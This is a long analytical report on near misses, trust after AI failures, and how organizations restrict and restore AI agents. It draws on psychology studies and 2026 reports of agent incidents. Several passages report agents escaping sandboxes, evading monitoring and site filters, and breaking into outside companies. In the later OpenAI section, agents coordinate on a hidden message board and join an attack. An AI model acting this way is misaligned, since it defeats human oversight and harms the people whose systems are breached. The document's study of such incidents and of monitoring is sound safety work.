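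The evidence doesn't support a precise figure for how long the effect lasts, so an organization that planned on its caution lasting a particular number of years would be guessing. Desai says knowledge from failure "stuck around for years", while knowledge from success was often fleeting. The drug data cover only eight years, so the drift back that the researchers observed must have taken less time than that. At NASA, 17 years separated the two accidents.

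The two studies can both be right, because they measured different things. Madsen and Desai found that lessons from failure last when they looked at how well organizations performed, while Haunschild and her coauthors found that the lessons fade when they looked at where firms put their effort. A firm can remember how to prevent the last accident long after it has stopped looking hard for the next one. NASA redesigned the booster joints after Challenger, and the joints never destroyed another shuttle, but it lost Columbia to a different hazard that it had also come to treat as routine.

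### Small failures in AI systems

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher, applied Vaughan's idea to AI in a 2025 blog post, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. He argued that companies increasingly treat the output of language models as trustworthy, even though they know attackers can manipulate it. In his view, they also mistake the absence of a successful attack for security. This matches the fifth step at NASA, when NASA counted the shuttle's safe return as evidence. But Rehberger argued by analogy, and he didn't measure whether any company's standards have moved.

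*The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (de Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2026) tries more systematically to connect small faults with later harm. The researchers started with 1,256 incidents in a public database, most of them documented by news stories. An AI classifier picked out 286 that happened at work, and the researchers could match 214 of those to tasks they had asked workers about. The 202 workers had said what they wanted from an AI system on each task, using 12 pairs of opposite traits, such as practical or imaginative. If an incident involved the opposite of a trait workers wanted, and would probably not have happened without it, the researchers counted the mismatch as a cause. A typical case would be a lawyer who needs precision and gets a system that makes things up. The researchers found such a mismatch in 179 of the 214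 incidents (84%).

That share is probably too high. Comparing 12 pairs of traits gives 12 chances to find a mismatch, and after an incident people can easily believe that a more precise system would have prevented it. The study also examined only cases that ended badly. If thousands of offices use a slightly unsuitable tool without trouble, a mismatch could be present in most incidents and still be a poor predictor of them. So the results support the view that serious trouble often has a mundane origin, but they don't show how likely any given fault is to cause it.

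The answers from the 197 developers surveyed are more suggestive. In 74% of the mismatches, the developers preferred the trait that had caused the problem, and they tended to put too much weight on speed and efficiency. Rasmussen described the same kind of pressure toward efficiency, although the developer study doesn't track whether design choices drifted over time.

AI companies now have very many minor incidents to learn from. In *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported for the news site Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. The steps included escaping sandboxes (closed test environments), hijacking websites and trying to avoid monitoring. Mills' sources said most of the cases so far had caused no known real-world harm.

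The total is hard to interpret. It includes failed attempts as well as successful ones, and it combines real use with internal tests. In some of those tests, the companies were trying to make the models misbehave. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, but Anthropic had designed those tests so that the model could not finish the task any other way. It is also unclear how many runs the total covers. Companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and at 500,000 runs, a 4% rate would produce 20,000 incidents.

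In *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, Marcus (2026) asks about the incidents left out of the claim that "most" caused no known harm. If 95% of 20,000 incidents caused no known harm, 1,000 did cause harm, and some of the other 19,000 may have caused harm that nobody has traced yet. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the break-ins by Anthropic's models also went undetected at first.

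### Safeguards or luck

A company could reasonably object that a long list of harmless incidents is good news, because if agents tried thousands of things they shouldn't have and almost nothing bad happened, the safeguards must be working. This is partly right, since a company that blocks and records an attempted escape has learned more than one that never looked. A high count may also reflect a more thorough search. ScienceBlog reports that near-miss reporting at NASA rose when leaders emphasized safety and the importance of their projects, and that Columbia launched when reporting was low. A small number of recorded near misses would have been falsely reassuring then.

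But the same list could come from a company that was merely lucky. Suppose agents make 1,000 dangerous attempts, and a monitor blocks 900. Each of the other 100 has a 1% chance of doing serious harm. The company will see no serious harm about 37% of the time, and it can truthfully report 1,000 incidents without a disaster. Only the 900 blocked attempts are evidence that the monitor works. It failed to block the other 100, so something else prevented harm in those cases.

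Counting the attempts a monitor stopped together with those that got past it hides how the risk would change if conditions changed. By the rule of three, 100 harmless escapes support an upper bound of about 3% on the chance that an escape does serious harm. If 100 of every 1,000 attempts escape, we should expect at most about 3 to do serious harm. If the next model is better at evading the monitor and 500 escape, that limit rises to about 15. A company that had recorded only "1,000 incidents, no harm" could not predict this increase.

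A safeguard can be relied on to stop the same harm next time, but luck can't. An access control that refuses a command will refuse it again, whereas an agent that deletes a database nobody happened to need might later delete an important one. The airline industry uses a similar distinction. Georgetown University, describing research on airlines by Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, quotes a definition of near misses as "outcomes that could have been worse but for the intervention of good fortune".

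Several incidents disclosed in 2026 can be sorted this way. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) collects press reports about OpenAI's agents. The last row of the table covers the Anthropic break-ins.

| Incident | What a safeguard did | What it left to chance |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox on September 20 | Monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes | Training ran for more than two hours longer before a person stopped it |
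| OpenAI agents sent over 16,000 requests to a United Nations data site from April to June | A filter on the site blocked some requests | The agents got around the filter |
| OpenAI agents posted 53 ChatGPT users' images online | Nothing reported at the time | The links were unlisted, so the harm depended on whether strangers found them |
| Anthropic's models broke into three companies | Nothing at the time | The models were trying to complete a security test, not to do damage |

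The alarm worked in the first case, but an alarm alone doesn't stop anything. In the other three, the harm stayed limited mostly because of what the agents happened to be trying to do or who happened to find the results. These four cases are not a fair sample, because attempts that a safeguard blocks immediately seldom make the news. The tens of thousands of cases in Mills' report may include many such blocked attempts. The companies could settle much of the dispute by publishing how many attempts a safeguard stopped, how many got through, and what limited the harm when they did.

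Some people at OpenAI regard the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as a one-off that better controls should prevent. Experts told Axios that the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic came from preventable weaknesses in human-built test environments (*Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, 2026). Both claims may be true, but NASA's engineers also found a specific, fixable cause each time an O-ring was damaged, and the repairs made the next flight seem safer than it was. A repair is better evidence of safety if the safeguard still stops the agent when the company afterwards reruns the incident without the lucky part, for instance by replacing an expired password with a working one.

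OpenAI paused training on its most capable models after the September escape, even though the escape had no reported victims. Unlike NASA, it did not treat the event as routine. But the pause came in the same week as embarrassing disclosures about user images and government websites. The drug-company research suggests that caution produced by outside pressure tends to fade when the pressure does, so OpenAI's reaction to a similar escape at a time of less outside pressure would be more informative.

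An organization that uses agents can check for drift in its standards without waiting for an accident. Before deployment, it should write down what it considers unacceptable, such as any access to a system outside the task, and then compare each incident with that original text instead of with last quarter's figures. If 1.5% of runs break the rule this year and 1.4% next year, a chart will show an improvement even though the original rule allowed no violations. There may be good reasons to relax the rule, but somebody should have to argue for the change openly. The lack of accidents so far should count for very little in that argument, particularly if nobody can say what prevented them.

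## Judging a single visible error

People can explain away a near miss because nothing bad followed. An error that does visible harm is harder to dismiss, and after one, people can lose much of the trust they gained in an AI system over months of good work. This may be an overreaction, or it may be justified, since one failure can be strong evidence that a system is dangerous. A sharp drop in trust doesn't by itself show which. Nearly all the experiments on this question measured individuals, mostly in one short session, so they are better evidence of how an organization's staff might react than of what the organization would decide.

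### Trust asymmetry and its limits

The best-known evidence that failures lower trust more than successes raise it comes from research on nuclear power. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) described a study in which people read 45 news items about a nuclear plant, such as that it trained its employees carefully or that someone had falsified its records. They rated how much each item would change their trust in the plant's managers. Eiser and White (2006) reanalyzed these ratings, which could range from −7 to +7, in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost*. On average, people rated bad news as lowering their trust by 4.73 points and good news as raising it by 3.07.

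Slovic suggested that bad events are often specific, like an accident or a lie, while good events are hard to pick out. For example, it is unclear how many good events make up a day of safe operation at a nuclear plant. The same is true of AI agents, since organizations don't write incident reports when an agent leaves a database alone.

One problem with the study is that the good and bad news weren't equally extreme. An employee who is drunk on the job is a bigger departure from normal than a plant that holds regular public hearings. In a follow-up study, Eiser and White found that the asymmetry depended on the kind of news. Single bad events changed trust almost twice as much as single good ones (1.55 points against 0.83, on a scale that went up to 3). For general policies, such as how a plant selects and trains its staff, good and bad news had almost exactly the same effect. The asymmetry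 is therefore strongest for single events, and people usually learn about an AI system's error through a single event.

People's existing attitudes also affect how they respond to good and bad news. When Eiser and White moved the same events from the nuclear industry to the pharmaceutical industry, which participants viewed less negatively, good news had a larger effect than bad news. In *Trust in Risky Messages*, White, Pahl and colleagues (2003) found that only people who already disliked food additives distrusted reassuring messages about them. When the additive was a vitamin, reassuring messages changed people's sense of the risk more than alarming ones did. In *New Information and Social Trust*, Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) reported that people who distrusted an industry still trusted it less than others did after hearing good news about it.

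Prejudice against unpopular industries does not fully explain the asymmetry. *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. People with clear views for or against it interpreted events in line with those views, but people in the middle gave more weight to bad news than to good news.

If a firm's staff react like this, the same incident report will affect readers differently. An engineer who likes the coding agent may see an exception, a colleague who never liked it may see confirmation of their doubts, and someone undecided may change their view the most. People can reasonably interpret an ambiguous incident in light of what they already believe, but counting that interpretation as new evidence is a mistake. If an engineer concludes from the agent's reliability that a user must have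 caused a deletion, she can't then cite the incident as another case in which the agent was not at fault.

### Algorithm aversion

After an error, an organization also has to compare the system with what it would use instead. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, showed that people can get this comparison wrong even when they have the relevant figures. In the first of their five studies, which had 2,367 participants in total, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data.

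The researchers varied what people saw before choosing between the model's forecasts and their own. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, another made 15 forecasts and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's forecasts or their own for the next ten students, earning $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth. The other studies offered similar choices, including one between the model and another participant.

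The model beat the human forecasters in all five studies. But people who had seen it perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it beat the human. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative, is called algorithm aversion.

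The loss of trust was a mistake in these experiments, because it led people to choose a worse forecaster and earn less. People can easily make the same mistake with an AI code reviewer. How much a missed bug should lower their trust depends on how many such bugs the human reviewers would have missed. But the experiments are a poor guide to judging severe misbehavior. Forecasts are nearly always off by some amount, so an inaccurate one is little surprise. If an agent deletes a customer's records without permission, it may have revealed a kind of behavior that nobody expected.

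There is little evidence about whole firms. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), a later paper by the same three researchers, cites Sanders and Manrodt's survey of 240 firms. Many of the firms did not use algorithms to forecast, and those that did made fewer errors. This fits the idea that avoiding algorithms leads to worse forecasts, though firms that use algorithms may also forecast better for other reasons. The three researchers also found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts, which suggests that part of the aversion comes from having to accept all of its errors.

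*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported the opposite preference in six experiments, in which people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to, because algorithm aversion is strongest after people have seen an algorithm make mistakes, and the participants in these six experiments mostly had not. People may well start out trusting algorithms and then lose that trust quickly when they see mistakes.

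Some people continue to rely on automation even after it fails. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) describes experiments by Victor Riley in which students had to correct the position of a moving marker while sorting characters into letters and numbers. They could hand the sorting to an automated system. About 35% did so under normal conditions and 50% when the workload was high, and the share did not fall after the system failed. In a later experiment, a third of pilots kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

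The effect of workload suggests that busy people may keep relying on a system they no longer trust because they can't manage without it. After an incident, a software team that has cut its reviewers could likewise report less trust in its agent without changing what it lets the agent do.

### The severity and timing of an error

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested whether users' trust depends on how serious an error is and when it happens. The researchers asked 364 people to imagine they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators looking for images harmful to children. Each person saw an AI classifier label 14 images.

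Depending on the group, the classifier made either no errors or one false alarm. The false alarm was severe or mild, and it came first, last or at a random point. The researchers had chosen the images after asking 117 other people how severe each error would be. After the last image, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came last. A mild error in the same position left trust at 3.35. The effect was clear only in the military setting, where a severe final error lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no error. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant.

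Moderators may still mind severe errors. A drop of 0.55 isn't small on this scale, and each of the 16 groups had only about 23 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. The two settings did not differ significantly in the overall analysis. The combined effect of severity and timing was also less certain when the researchers left out the groups that saw no error (p = 0.08).

The effect of timing is hard to justify from the evidence people saw. Everyone who saw an error saw 13 correct labels and one wrong one, and if the classifier stayed the same throughout, the order of those labels isn't evidence of how reliable it is. Timing may have mattered partly because people rated their trust immediately after the last image. Those who saw an error first had time to change their minds, and one described the classifier as going from "bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".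 The study can't show whether people who saw a late error would have recovered their trust in the same way.

In real deployments, a recent error can deserve extra weight because the system may have changed. If an agent works well for months and then fails two days after a model update, the earlier months are weaker evidence about the new model. Engineers should check whether anything changed shortly before the failure. If nothing did, the failure should count the same as an older one.

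Severity is a better reason to lose trust. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." A severe error means that the next one could do more harm, so people can reasonably trust the system less even if their estimate of its error rate stays the same.

The severity of the error may also explain an apparent conflict with earlier work. In one experiment by Eiser and White, managers of a nuclear plant gained trust when they shut it down and warned residents in response to an alarm that turned out to be faulty. That false alarm showed caution and caused some inconvenience, whereas a false alarm in a military setting could get an innocent person killed. Freel and colleagues did not test how people react when the classifier makes the opposite error and misses a real threat, and that reaction may be different.

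Research on employees also found that severity mattered. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) describes a University at Buffalo study of more than 300 working adults, who read about using an AI system to make decisions at work. The researchers described the system either as highly competent or in neutral terms, then said it had made no errors, minor errors or major errors. People were more forgiving of minor errors, especially if they had read that the system was highly competent. Trust fell sharply after major errors, whichever description they had read.

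Participants responded to imaginary situations, so the study shows how employees expect to feel, not what they would do. A sentence calling a system competent is also much weaker than an opinion formed over years, which may be why it did so little to protect trust. The results still suggest that a vendor's or manager's assurances won't preserve trust after a serious failure. Arguably they shouldn't, because the failure is evidence that the assurances were wrong.

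### People who do not react at all

The averages in these experiments can hide very different individual reactions. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. In each of 30 rounds, participants decided whether to use the AI's answer and then learned whether it was correct. They also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely the AI was to be right in future.

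People left their report unchanged in 67.3% of rounds. They were more likely to change it if the result had surprised them, and slightly more likely to change it after an error than after a correct answer. Across all rounds, they adjusted their reports by about half the amount given by a standard Bayesian calculation. When they did change a report, the adjustment was close to the Bayesian amount. That comparison leaves out the rounds where people didn't react, so it isn't evidence that they are good at updating.

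Some participants never changed their report during a task, and some never changed it in the whole experiment. Those who never changed it in the whole experiment were off by an average of 29.5 percentage points at both the start and the end of a task. Other participants started out about as inaccurate but reduced their average error to 21.1 points.

As Biswas and colleagues point out, someone who reports the same level of trust as before may still have changed their mind. They may round to the nearest ten, or not bother to move the slider for a small change. But the finding is a good reason for organizations to look beyond average trust scores after an incident. An average drop of 10 points could mean that everyone became slightly more careful, or that a fifth of the team lowered their scores by 50 points while the rest did not react and might carry on reviewing exactly as before.

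### A model with unequal weights

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple mathematical model of how trust changes with experience. It keeps a running total of good experience, α, and bad experience, β. The predicted level of trust, between 0 and 1, is

α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount to β. If a failure adds more than a success does, the model can reproduce trust asymmetry.

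For example, suppose someone has 20 units of good experience and 2 units of bad, so her trust is 20/22, or 0.91. Suppose a success adds 1 unit and a failure adds 10. One more success would raise her trust by less than half a percentage point, but one failure would lower it to 20/32, or 0.63. To get back to 0.91, she would need 100 successes in a row, which would bring her to 120/132. If a failure added only 1 unit, her trust would fall to 0.87 and recover after 10 successes.

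The weight of 10 is only an illustration; Guo and Yang's own example uses a ratio of 2.5. They tested the model on 39 people who worked with simulated drones for 100 rounds, and found that failures carried more weight than successes for most of them. The model's predictions were off by about 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.10 and 0.14 for two older models. It predicted poorly for some people, whose trust swung widely, and four participants reported very low trust almost throughout.

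In the model, a failure also matters less after a long history. Someone with 2,000 units of good experience and 200 of bad also has a trust level of 0.91, but a failure worth 10 units lowers it by less than half a percentage point. If an agent fails once in every 1,000 tasks, the person's trust eventually settles around 0.99, even though each failure counts ten times as much as a success. Trust asymmetry therefore doesn't keep people wary of rare failures for long.

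*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a computer simulation. Each failure counted for more than each success, but failures did not outweigh successes overall as long as the simulated people had ways to rebuild trust. Trust was highest in a scenario where an unreliable robot completed only a third of its tasks. No real people took part, so the simulation shows what can follow from certain assumptions about trust, not how common the pattern is.

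### What one failure shows

Whether people react correctly to a failure depends on how much more likely the failure would be if the system were dangerous than if it were safe. A model of how people react therefore can't show, on its own, whether their reaction is right.

Suppose engineers give a 5% chance to a hidden tendency that makes an agent delete data without permission in 1 out of every 1,000 tasks where it is able to. If the agent doesn't have this tendency, it makes such a deletion only once in a million of these tasks. The agent then deletes a customer database. This was 1,000 times as likely if the hidden tendency exists, so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 1,000:

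(0.05 / 0.95) × 1,000 ≈ 53

Odds of 53 to 1 are a probability of about 98%. One failure has turned a remote worry into near certainty.

This assumes that the agent's clean record never included tasks in which it could delete data. If it had already completed 10,000 such tasks without a failure, the engineers should have almost ruled out the hidden tendency before the failure happened, because an agent with that tendency would get through that many tasks only about once in 22,000 attempts. The failure would still multiply the odds of the tendency by 1,000, but would raise its probability to only about 0.2%.

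| Clean tasks where deletion was possible | Probability of the hidden tendency before the failure | Probability after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 1.9% | 95% |
| 5,000 | 0.04% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002% | 0.2% |

If the agent has no relevant record, the engineers should expect about 980 more unauthorized deletions in the next million tasks of this kind. If it has 10,000 relevant clean tasks, they should expect three or four. But the agent's overall record could be identical in both cases, for instance 10,000 tasks of some sort completed without an error. In the unequal-weights model, trust would fall from 0.91 to 0.63 either way. That drop is much too small if the agent has no relevant record, and probably too large if it has 10,000 relevant clean tasks.

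The calculation also shows that giving failures more weight than successes isn't irrational in itself. If the question is whether a system fails once in 1,000 tasks or once in a million, a single failure offsets the evidence from about 6,900 clean tasks. If the question is whether a drone is right 90% or 70% of the time, a failure offsets only about four successes. Someone who always gives one failure the weight of ten successes will therefore overreact to the drone's errors and badly underreact to a severe failure that was supposed to be almost impossible.

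The 0.2% figure is less reassuring than it looks because the engineers considered only two possibilities. Suppose they had also given a 1% chance to a weaker tendency that causes an unauthorized deletion in 1 out of 10,000 tasks. An agent with this tendency could easily complete 10,000 tasks without a failure. After the deletion, the probability of the weaker tendency rises from 1% to about 28%. So even a long, relevant clean record doesn't show that the failure was just bad luck.

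As with any clean record, model updates and unnoticed failures can move the engineers closer to the top row of the table. The hardest part is often deciding which past tasks were relevant. An agent may have deleted temporary files many times but never before faced the kind of situation that led it to delete a database, such as a cleanup instruction with no environment specified.

### Errors that people can see

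Everything so far assumes that people know about the failure. Guo and Yang's model explicitly assumes that the user learns the result right after each task. If an agent does something harmful and nobody notices, the user will count the task as a success.

This can make trust respond to the wrong things. If the agent sends a customer an email with an embarrassing mistake, the person whose trust stands at 0.91 lowers it to 0.63. If the agent writes the same email correctly but also copies the customer's password to a public website, and she doesn't find out, her trust rises slightly. Severity affects trust, as the image experiment showed, but only once somebody has seen the error and understood how serious it is. Ordinary errors are more common and often easier to recognize, so they will account for most changes in trust.

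Better checking can make a system look worse. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 people planned a course schedule with a human advisor. In some groups, the advisor failed to notice that a course was invalid. The error was always corrected before the schedule was final, in some groups by an AI assistant. People who had seen an error trusted the advisor less, even though they received a valid schedule. The AI assistant gained no trust for catching the error.

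In that experiment a person made the error and an AI system caught it, and the reverse arrangement may not work in exactly the same way. If it does, better monitoring could lead an organization to trust an agent less. Suppose two departments use the same agent, which attempts ten unauthorized actions a year in each. One department's monitor catches nine of them, and the other department notices only one. The first department is better protected, but it will have a longer list of incidents and may trust the agent less while giving its monitor little credit. A manager who compared the two lists could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent is safer in the second department.

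Openness involves a similar conflict. Eiser and White asked people how their trust in a nuclear plant's managers would change after various events, only some of which the managers had disclosed. Trust fell heavily when managers had missed a real danger and weren't open about it. It fell much less when they publicly admitted they had been wrong to ignore signs of corrosion, even though the corrosion had led to a toxic release. People seem fairly tolerant of serious errors when someone admits to them.

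An AI vendor therefore has good reason to disclose a failure that would come out anyway, but less reason to disclose one that customers would probably never discover, because an undiscovered failure doesn't reduce their trust. Rare severe failures can go undiscovered, since they may leave no visible damage. Customers who want to hear about them will need something stronger than the vendor's concern for its reputation, such as a contract that requires the vendor to report them.

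### How distrust spreads

A failure can also lower trust in systems that had nothing to do with it. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, studied how people respond to failures in government services. They found that people generalize from one AI system's failure to other AI systems more than they generalize from one person's failure to other people. They attribute this to people seeing AI systems as more alike than humans are.

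Distrust of one person can also spread to others. In one experiment that Eiser and White describe, a doctor who wrongly judged a situation to be safe lost a lot of trust, and trust in doctors in general also fell, though by less. AI may differ in how far the distrust spreads.

This generalization is often justified for AI because two products may run on the same model, whereas two human officials have separate minds. Suppose that, after the deleted database, a firm is almost certain that its coding agent has a hidden tendency to delete data. It had estimated a 5% chance that its customer service agent, built on the same model, has the same tendency. If engineers think there is a 70% chance that the problem lies in the model and a 30% chance that it comes from how they set up the coding agent, the firm should raise its estimate for the customer service agent from 5% to about 70%. Its estimate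 for an agent built on another company's model should rise less, but probably still somewhat, because developers train their models in similar ways.

Employees often can't tell which systems are related. After an AI agent fails, they may lose trust in every tool with "AI" in its name, including a forecasting program that has nothing in common with the agent. They may also keep trusting another vendor's product because they don't know it uses the same model as the agent. A list of which model each tool runs on would help with both mistakes, if someone updates it when vendors switch models.

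Distrust also spreads between colleagues, most of whom will hear about a failure rather than see it. *TIP* (2023), a mathematical model of trust in teams of people and robots, treats such reports as indirect experience. A team member compares a colleague's trust in a robot with her own and adjusts hers. The model assumes that people report their trust honestly and can express it as a single number, but both assumptions may fail in a real office.

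Sharing experience is useful, because one engineer sees only a small part of what an agent does. But an engineer can hear about the same failure several times and mistake it for several failures. In the earlier example, 10,000 relevant clean tasks kept the probability of the hidden tendency at about 0.2% after one deletion. An engineer who hears about that deletion from two colleagues and counts it twice would estimate about 71%, which would be right if there had been two deletions. She can check this in a shared incident log that lists each failure once, with its date and the system involved.

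## Deciding what to restrict after a failure and when to restore it

Losing trust in an AI system protects people only once someone changes what the system is allowed to do. After a failure, an organization can shut the system down, take away one permission, or require a person's approval where the system used to act alone. Later it has to decide whether to lift the restriction, usually when people are less alarmed and miss the convenience. Most of the evidence on these decisions concerns whole organizations, unlike the experiments on trust, but it comes from public controversies, reader surveys and companies' own statements.

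### Systems that organizations abandoned

*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organizations abandon AI systems, using a crowdsourced database of AI incidents and controversies. Of the database's 2,109 entries, 143 mentioned a response such as a suspension or withdrawal. The researchers excluded 52 of these because they did not concern an AI system or the organization had not really abandoned it. In 85% of the remaining 91 cases, the organization had abandoned the system after deploying it.

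Ethical concerns, most often about bias or privacy, played a part in 81 of the 91 cases. Stakeholder feedback, such as a public backlash or an investigative news story, played a part in 48 (the paper's table gives 45), about twice as many as the 23 involving poor performance.

This may be partly because the cases came from a database of controversies, which will mostly contain systems that people criticized in public. In a survey by the same researchers, practitioners described 12 projects that their organizations had dropped and 5 that they thought should have ended but didn't. Development problems such as missing data figured in 14 of these 17 projects, a lack of resources in 9, and ethical concerns in only 3. Most of the dropped projects ended before deployment, so the public had little chance to object.

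Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, describe how public pressure builds. They studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which had led an organization to abandon the system, and found six phases that can repeat or overlap:

1. Discovery: people learn that a system exists or that it does harm.
2. Diagnosis: critics gather evidence about how it behaves.
3. Dissemination: they publicize what they found.
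4. Dialogue: the system's owner answers them, sometimes only after months or years.
5. Decision: the owner, a court or a regulator decides whether to keep, repair or end the system.
6. Death: the owner winds the system down and has to deal with the harm it did.

Publicity can matter more than new technical evidence. Oregon's Department of Human Services had spent four years piloting software to predict child maltreatment. It decided to halt the pilot two weeks after the Associated Press published a story about it. In those two weeks a US senator had contacted the department, but the software had presumably not become any worse. Whenever a court or agency forced an organization to stop using a system, the process took much longer, always years. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose home care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and over $40,000 on experts to get a settlement.

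These cases can't show how often a failure leads an organization to restrict a system, because nobody knows how many failures led to no response or to an unannounced change of settings. Johnson and colleagues also chose cases with plenty of public documentation, which favors the most publicized disputes. The reasons given for restrictions come largely from press reports and public statements, so an organization that dropped a system because it became too expensive may be recorded as having dropped it on principle.

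The database study has a more serious gap for anyone deciding when to restore a system, because it left out systems that their owners later updated or reinstated, though Chappidi and Singh came across several. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe but continued in Pittsburgh. HireVue, which sells software for screening job applicants, removed facial analysis from its product and kept the rest. Malta stopped a video surveillance program and years later appointed a new board to oversee it. HireVue's choice is the closest to the one a firm usually faces with an AI agent, since the firm can remove one ability and keep the rest of the system.

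### Harm that outlasts a shutdown

Shutting down a system doesn't undo what it has already done. In most cases where an organization abandoned a deployed system, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that the organization reviewed the system's past decisions. Rejected job applications, for example, seem to have stayed rejected.

The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm from 2013 to 2019 to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Johnson and colleagues cite this as one of the few cases where a system's owner paid for the harm, at €30,000 per family. But *AI Debris* (Frimpong, 2026) reports that payments had reached fewer than half of the recognized victims by 2021. Frimpong argues that withdrawn systems also leave behind distorted records, staff who have lost the skill to do the work themselves, and disputes about who was responsible. The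 Dutch case is well documented because parliament investigated it. Frimpong's other example, a hiring tool that Amazon discontinued, is much weaker evidence, as he acknowledges, because nobody has independently studied how it affected Amazon's later hiring.

An agent can leave more behind than a scoring system does. It may have written code that is still running, changed customer records, or copied a password somewhere it shouldn't be. Switching the agent off doesn't undo any of this, so a firm also has to search for what the agent changed and replace any password it could have read. The firm should save the logs first, because an engineer who resets the environment to get everyone working again may erase the only record of what happened.

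A firm that takes away an agent's permissions needs people who can do the agent's work, or at least review it competently. If it has already cut those people, it may restore the permissions to clear a backlog, regardless of what it has learned about the failure.

### The OpenAI incidents of 2026

The most prominent failures of AI agents in 2026 happened at OpenAI, a company that develops them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they also broke into four services that OpenAI did not name. The agents had been leaving each other messages for months on a board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents had communicated there and about 700 had joined the attack.

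Other cases came out more slowly. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI took 84 days to tell the Australian government, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. By mid-October, the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). It had also informed more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). These counts aren't comparable, since one case can affect many organizations.

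Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told MIT Technology Review that the known break-outs belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June. They involved the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which he said the company had since dropped. If he is right, the 19 cases are much weaker evidence of a general problem than 19 unrelated failures would be. But dropping the old procedures was not enough, because another model reached the internet without permission in September, after OpenAI had introduced new safeguards.

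### How OpenAI restricted its models and restored their access

OpenAI's response is one of the better documented cases of an organization restricting an AI system and later restoring it. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Fairly soon it let them run code again in a more limited and secure way. It then considered the rest of the suspended work one workload at a time, and some had to change before they could resume.

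OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the newest models it planned to release. This pause lasted two weeks, but the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. The conditions for resuming work included stronger isolation from the internet and wider use of automated monitors. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring would add roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

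OpenAI set stricter conditions for more capable models. On August 7, it decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached the level of hacking ability that its safety policy calls "Critical", and it required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. Many Astra workloads were still on hold on August 18. OpenAI moved safety research to the new environments first, which makes sense if that research could help it decide what else to restore.

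The break-in probably added urgency, but OpenAI might have restricted Astra without it, because the new model was itself dangerous. The company told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", and its policy already required a pause once a model reached the Critical level.

Outsiders could not judge whether the restoration was justified. OpenAI wrote the conditions, decided which workloads met them, and did not publish the test results behind each decision. Forlini pointed out that the company had not yet explained key details of the attack, so it was hard to say whether the new protocols were adequate.

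Under one of the new rules, OpenAI aimed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity that might have crossed a critical security boundary. Staff were to pause the run unless they could establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. A month later, according to press reports on the September escape, monitoring raised the alarm within 15 minutes but training continued for more than two hours. Either staff didn't follow the rule or it didn't cover that run. An automatic pause that lasts until a person cancels it would have avoided the delay, though false alarms would also interrupt some runs.

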